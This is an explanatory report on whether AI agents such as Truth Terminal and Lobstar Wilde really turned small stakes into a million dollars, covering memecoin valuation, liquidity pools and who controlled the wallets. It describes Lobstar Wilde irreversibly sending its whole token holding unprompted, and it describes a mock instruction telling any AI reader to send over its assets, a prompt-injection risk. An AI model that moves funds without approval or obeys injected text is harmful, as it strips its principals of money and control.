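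The value of the gift changed widely within weeks. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) put 1.93 million GOAT at about $635,000 on 15 October. Five days later the account misspelled "groups", and some traders decided a human must be writing the posts. GOAT fell nearly 60%, to a low of $0.21, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. At that price the gift was worth about $405,000. After the coin reached a record high later that month, Unchained valued the holding at roughly $1.4 million.

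Other people sent tokens because the wallet was famous. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard, since anyone who looked it up would see the names of the coins in it. It soon held more than 300 kinds of token, most with no real value. The value of one holding, SCOOP, fell from over $7 million to $4.4 million in a morning.

By January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 different tokens with a paper value of $43 million, according to Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*. Over $25 million of that, or 58%, was in one token, BORI.

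### The sale of Fartcoin

Truth Terminal was also the largest holder of Fartcoin, another memecoin inspired by its posts. On 21 January an anonymous buyer bought a large part of this holding in a private, over-the-counter sale. The buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would affect the market price.

Vasileva reports that about 15 million Fartcoin left the wallet in the deal and that another 5.1 million, worth $7.4 million, remained. At the $1.45 price quoted two days later, the 15 million would have been worth about $21.8 million. The price the buyer paid is not public.

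Part of the proceeds went into more GOAT, so that cash became paper value again. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* reports that GOAT rose about 16% in a day after Ayrey announced the sale, while Fartcoin fell about as much. The news moved both prices even though the private deal had kept the tokens off the market.

The wallet's present value is unknown. The $43 million figure is almost two years old, and several of the tokens behind it had risen sharply in the weeks before. Multiplying the old holdings by today's prices would not establish the current value, because the foundation that now manages the wallet may have sold, bought or received tokens since.

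### Who controlled the money and the posts

Whoever has a crypto wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what the wallet contains. Ayrey said in October 2024 that he controlled Truth Terminal's wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity. Blockworks reported the same month that Truth Terminal could not sign transactions, so it could not have sold any tokens by itself.

In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation to hold the wallets and the project's intellectual property. He described the arrangement as a kind of guardianship and hoped to eventually make Truth Terminal autonomous. Orb's *TruthTerminal Truth Collective Multisig Transaction History* labels one Solana wallet a "multisig", a type of wallet that normally needs several key holders to approve a payment. Requiring several approvals protects the money from a single thief or bad decision, but people still give those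 approvals.

IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* reports that Ayrey also approved Truth Terminal's posts and decided whom it interacted with. Ayrey said that the model wrote all its own tweets and that he did not put messages into its prompts. Both accounts can be true, since he could reject tweets without writing any. Pirate Wires mentions material he did not let it tweet and a filter he later built to reduce its conversations about crypto.

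The filter was useful because promoters were constantly asking Truth Terminal to mention their tokens. The agent once posted about a token because an account had threatened to throw the agent into a bathtub with a microwave, which shows little business planning.

People also arranged the Fartcoin sale. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that Ayrey and a financial committee discussed how to manage the assets without disturbing the market, then accepted the anonymous offer. Truth Terminal repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, so if it had held the keys, it might have had no money left to count toward the test.

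### How Truth Terminal does on each condition

| Condition | Suleyman's reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting money | Fails, with $50,000 and constant additions | Fails |
| A deadline | Doubtful, since six months passed but nobody set a limit | Fails |
| No human decisions | Fails, because people managed the money | Fails |
| Lawful and honest conduct | No reported breach | Doubtful |
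| Gains from selling or trading | Fails, because the tokens were gifts | Fails |
| Realised cash after running costs | Not required | Unproven, since the sale price and costs are not public |

Under Suleyman's reading, Ayrey can approve posts and sign documents, but he can't decide which assets to sell, to whom and when, because those decisions are the main work of an investor.

Even if only cash counts, Truth Terminal's wallet has probably produced more than $500,000, or ten times Andreessen's grant. If the buyer took all 15 million Fartcoin at a 95% discount to the quoted price, the sale still brought in about $1.1 million. Most of the $43 million, however, was never cash.

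That money still does not count, because it came from selling gifted tokens. The formula for the multiple subtracts money added later, which here means the value of each token when it arrived. This leaves only the rise in price after each gift, and nobody has published the figures needed to calculate it. Truth Terminal therefore has no multiple or log score.

Truth Terminal had not agreed to promote most of the tokens it received, which weakens the argument that they were payment for advertising rather than gifts. Its defenders could still argue this, since many senders wanted publicity, and their case is better than the one for counting charity donations because the senders hoped for something in return. But if Truth Terminal had agreed to promote the tokens, its posts would have been paid advertisements, and the honesty condition would require it to tell readers so.

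### Why paper value overstates cash

Many memecoins trade through a pool, a program that holds a stock of tokens and a stock of money and will trade with anyone. In the most common design, the pool sets its price so that every trade leaves this product unchanged, ignoring fees:

tokens in the pool × dollars in the pool = constant

Suppose a pool contains 10 million tokens and $1 million. At the quoted price of 10 cents, an agent with another 20 million tokens appears to have $2 million. When it sells them all, the pool ends up with 30 million tokens, three times as many as before, so its dollars must fall to a third of $1 million, or $333,333. The agent receives the other $666,667, and the quoted price drops 89%, to about 1.1 cents.

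The same rule gives the cash from a sale of any size:

cash = quoted value ÷ (1 + tokens sold ÷ tokens in the pool)

The table assumes that the agent began with $100,000, has spent all of it and now owns nothing but tokens.

| Tokens held | Quoted value | Multiple on paper | Cash from selling | Multiple in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100,000 | 1 | $90,909 | 0.91 |
| 10 million | $1 million | 10 | $500,000 | 5 |
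| 20 million | $2 million | 20 | $666,667 | 6.7 |
| 100 million | $10 million | 100 | $909,091 | 9.1 |

The agent with 20 million tokens passes on paper, with a log score of 1.30, but fails in cash, with a score of 0.82. It could not pass in cash with any number of tokens, because the pool holds only $1 million and selling tokens can never empty it completely. If the pool held twice as many tokens and dollars, selling the 20 million tokens would bring in exactly $1 million.

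Selling in small batches doesn't help unless other people buy in between, because the pool ends up with the same amounts as after one large sale. A seller can wait for new buyers, but anyone can watch a public wallet, and other holders may rush to sell first. A private sale avoids the pool, which is presumably why Ayrey and the committee chose one.

The blog Am I Stronger Yet, which disputed the AI millionaire story in October 2024, gives a more extreme example. Its author imagines issuing 150,000,001 "Stevecoins" and selling one to a friend for a dollar. At that price the other 150 million are worth $150 million, but nobody would pay that for them.

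Official valuations also allow for this problem. Donald Trump's financial disclosure covers 15.75 billion tokens from his family's crypto company. They are worth more than $920 million at the market price, but White, who writes a newsletter about the crypto industry, reports that the disclosure values them at "over $50 million". Part of the gap is due to restrictions on selling, and the rest is due to the price drop that a large sale would cause. Truth Terminal's BORI tokens presented a similar problem. Vasileva warns that selling such tokens quickly would more or less kill the projects behind them.

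### Lobstar Wilde

Lobstar Wilde was a more serious attempt to make money. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent and on 20 February 2026 gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, Solana's currency. This was half of Suleyman's $100,000, and Pash told the agent to turn it into $1 million, a 20-fold return. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) says the agent was supposed to do this by algorithmic trading.

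Strangers almost immediately created a token called LOBSTAR, gave the agent 5% of the supply and arranged for its wallet to receive fees from the token, according to ForkLog.

An X user called treasure David then told the agent that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent tried to send him tokens worth $300 to $320, according to SolanaFloor, but sent its entire holding of more than 52 million LOBSTAR. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the transfer at $441,000, while ForkLog puts it at about $250,000. The price was moving quickly, so both figures could be correct for different moments.

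Pash's explanation resembles what went wrong at Andon Labs' shop and café. After a crash erased its conversation record, the agent no longer accounted for the 5% allocation it had received, so it misjudged what was in its wallet. There may also have been a decimal-point error. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports that the agent sent 1,000 times as many tokens as it intended.

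The recipient's sale is a good test of whether the tokens' quoted value could be turned into cash. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that he sold some of the tokens for about $40,000, or 9% of the quoted value of the whole gift. Other reports say that he sold them all. If so, and if he sold into a single liquidity pool of the usual kind, that pool held only about $44,000.

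Just before the mistake, Lobstar Wilde had a nearly tenfold return on paper. If it still had its original $50,000, its tokens brought the total to about $492,000, a multiple of 9.8 and a log score of 0.99. The multiple falls to 1.8 if the tokens are counted at a cash value of $40,000, and to 1 if they are excluded because they were a gift.

The wallet's later balance and any trading results are unknown, so Lobstar Wilde has no final score. The transfer may not have cost it any of Pash's money, but it shows that the agent could move funds without waiting for approval, which Truth Terminal could not do. Under Suleyman's reading, Pash could have approved each payment, and he might have stopped this one after a glance at the number of tokens. Blockchain transfers are irreversible, so he could not recall it.

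The mistake also brought publicity, and BlockEden.xyz reports that LOBSTAR rose 190%. Traders bid up the token because its agent had given away nearly everything it owned, so the price was a poor measure of how well the agent managed money.

### Agents that hold their own keys

Engineers have tried to remove doubt about who controls an agent's wallet. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes TEE_HEE, an agent with sole control of an X account and an Ethereum wallet. Its passwords and keys are inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading its contents.

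Nous Research argues that agents such as Truth Terminal cannot prove their autonomy. This design would address that objection for control of the keys, but it would not show whether the agent chose its own strategy, since a person still writes the program and its first instructions. It also doesn't help the agent find customers. TEE_HEE demonstrates secure control but has no reported profit to score.

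Giving an agent a wallet became much easier in February 2026, when the crypto exchange Coinbase released a tool that can provide one to any agent. White, in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*, responded with a mock instruction telling any AI that read it to send her all its assets. The weakness is real, because an agent that reads messages from the public may obey one of them. Claudius lost some stock when people tricked it at the Wall Street Journal's vending machine, but an agent with full control of a wallet could lose everything in one payment.

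### The claim in Metatrends

Metatrends says Truth Terminal has proved that an agent can turn $100,000 into $1 million "without you lifting a finger". Its evidence is that the bot's wallet "exploded" from $50,000 to over $1 million. That rise would be a multiple of at least 20, or a log score of at least 1.30.

The $1 million came from tokens that people had sent for free, not from trading the $50,000 grant. Andreessen's money arrived in a Bitcoin wallet, and the Daily Dot found that whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of the money through a series of other wallets. The tokens arrived three months later in a separate Solana wallet, which started empty. Am I Stronger Yet made the same point in 2024, more than a year before Suleyman's conversation with Metatrends author Peter Diamandis.

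Diamandis's better argument is that Truth Terminal created value through marketing. It gained 8,000 followers in its first week online, according to Pirate Wires, and had about a quarter of a million by the following March. Its posts inspired coins that traders valued at billions of dollars. Am I Stronger Yet calls this a story about crypto culture that reveals very little about AI. That seems too dismissive, because most people who post jokes on X do not start a market, and the model had suggested a token to Andreessen months before GOAT existed.

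But attracting attention is only one part of Suleyman's test, and in this case the attention was the product. Truth Terminal did not design the coin and could not have sold any. Its followers also cared a lot that it was an AI, as the crash over a misspelled word showed. Like the AI Village's donors, some of them were paying for a novelty, and a second or third bot with the same jokes would probably attract less money.

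A similar claim was possible before Suleyman published his test. In May 2023, Fortune reported that Turbo, a memecoin an artist had created with help from OpenAI's GPT-4, had reached a market capitalisation of $77 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023). That figure includes tokens owned by other people, so it was neither the artist's profit nor GPT-4's. The artist said it was hard to build a community alone from a bedroom, which suggests that he did much of the work of finding buyers.

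| Case | Who decided | Who supplied the audience | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | The model wrote posts; Ayrey approved them and managed the money with a committee | The model's posts, helped by Andreessen and crypto traders | Token transfers, but not the sale price or costs |
| Lobstar Wilde | The agent could send money; Pash set the goal | Strangers who created and traded the token | Token transfers, but not running costs |
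| Turbo | The artist, with GPT-4's help | The artist and crypto traders | The token's price and transfers, but not how much of the work was GPT-4's |

### Businesses whose owners report the results

Some owners of small online businesses also say that an agent is in charge. Running Unattended, for example, has a budget of $100, a limit of 60 days and a target of $10,000. If the target is a final balance, the agent would need a 100-fold return, for a log score of 2, which means doubling its money about every nine days. The gain would be $9,900, about 1% of the $900,000 that Suleyman's test requires. If the target is revenue, it would be much easier to reach.

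Sixty days of computation would cost $8,000, or 80 times the starting $100, at the monthly running cost of the agents in Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial. An owner who paid that bill separately could report that $100 had become $10,000, even though $8,100 had gone into the project. A cheaper model or a less active agent would improve that return, so a report of the result should include the computing bill.

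Human decisions are harder for an outsider to see. An owner can change the agent's instructions after a bad week, reject a product or restart the run, and still feel that the agent did the work. Metatrends advises readers to try giving an agent $100 and points them to the HustleGPT experiments of 2023, in which people carried out business instructions from GPT-4. Those experiments tested whether a person with an AI adviser could make money. A dated log of everything the owner did would let others judge how much of the business the agent ran.

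The owner may also be the main source of customers. Someone with 20,000 followers who posts daily updates about an AI business is advertising it for free, and some of those followers will buy out of curiosity. Recording where each customer came from would separate these sales from sales to customers the agent found. It would also reveal purchases by the owner or the agent, such as the $5 that the Grok agent paid itself.

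A screenshot of a payments page is weak evidence because it may show revenue before refunds, advertising and fees are deducted. Bank statements, payment records and computing bills together would be much better, especially if an outsider checked them. Even published accounts can leave the result in doubt, as they do at Andon Market. The owner should also announce the start date and rules before the run begins, so that nobody can leave out failed attempts.
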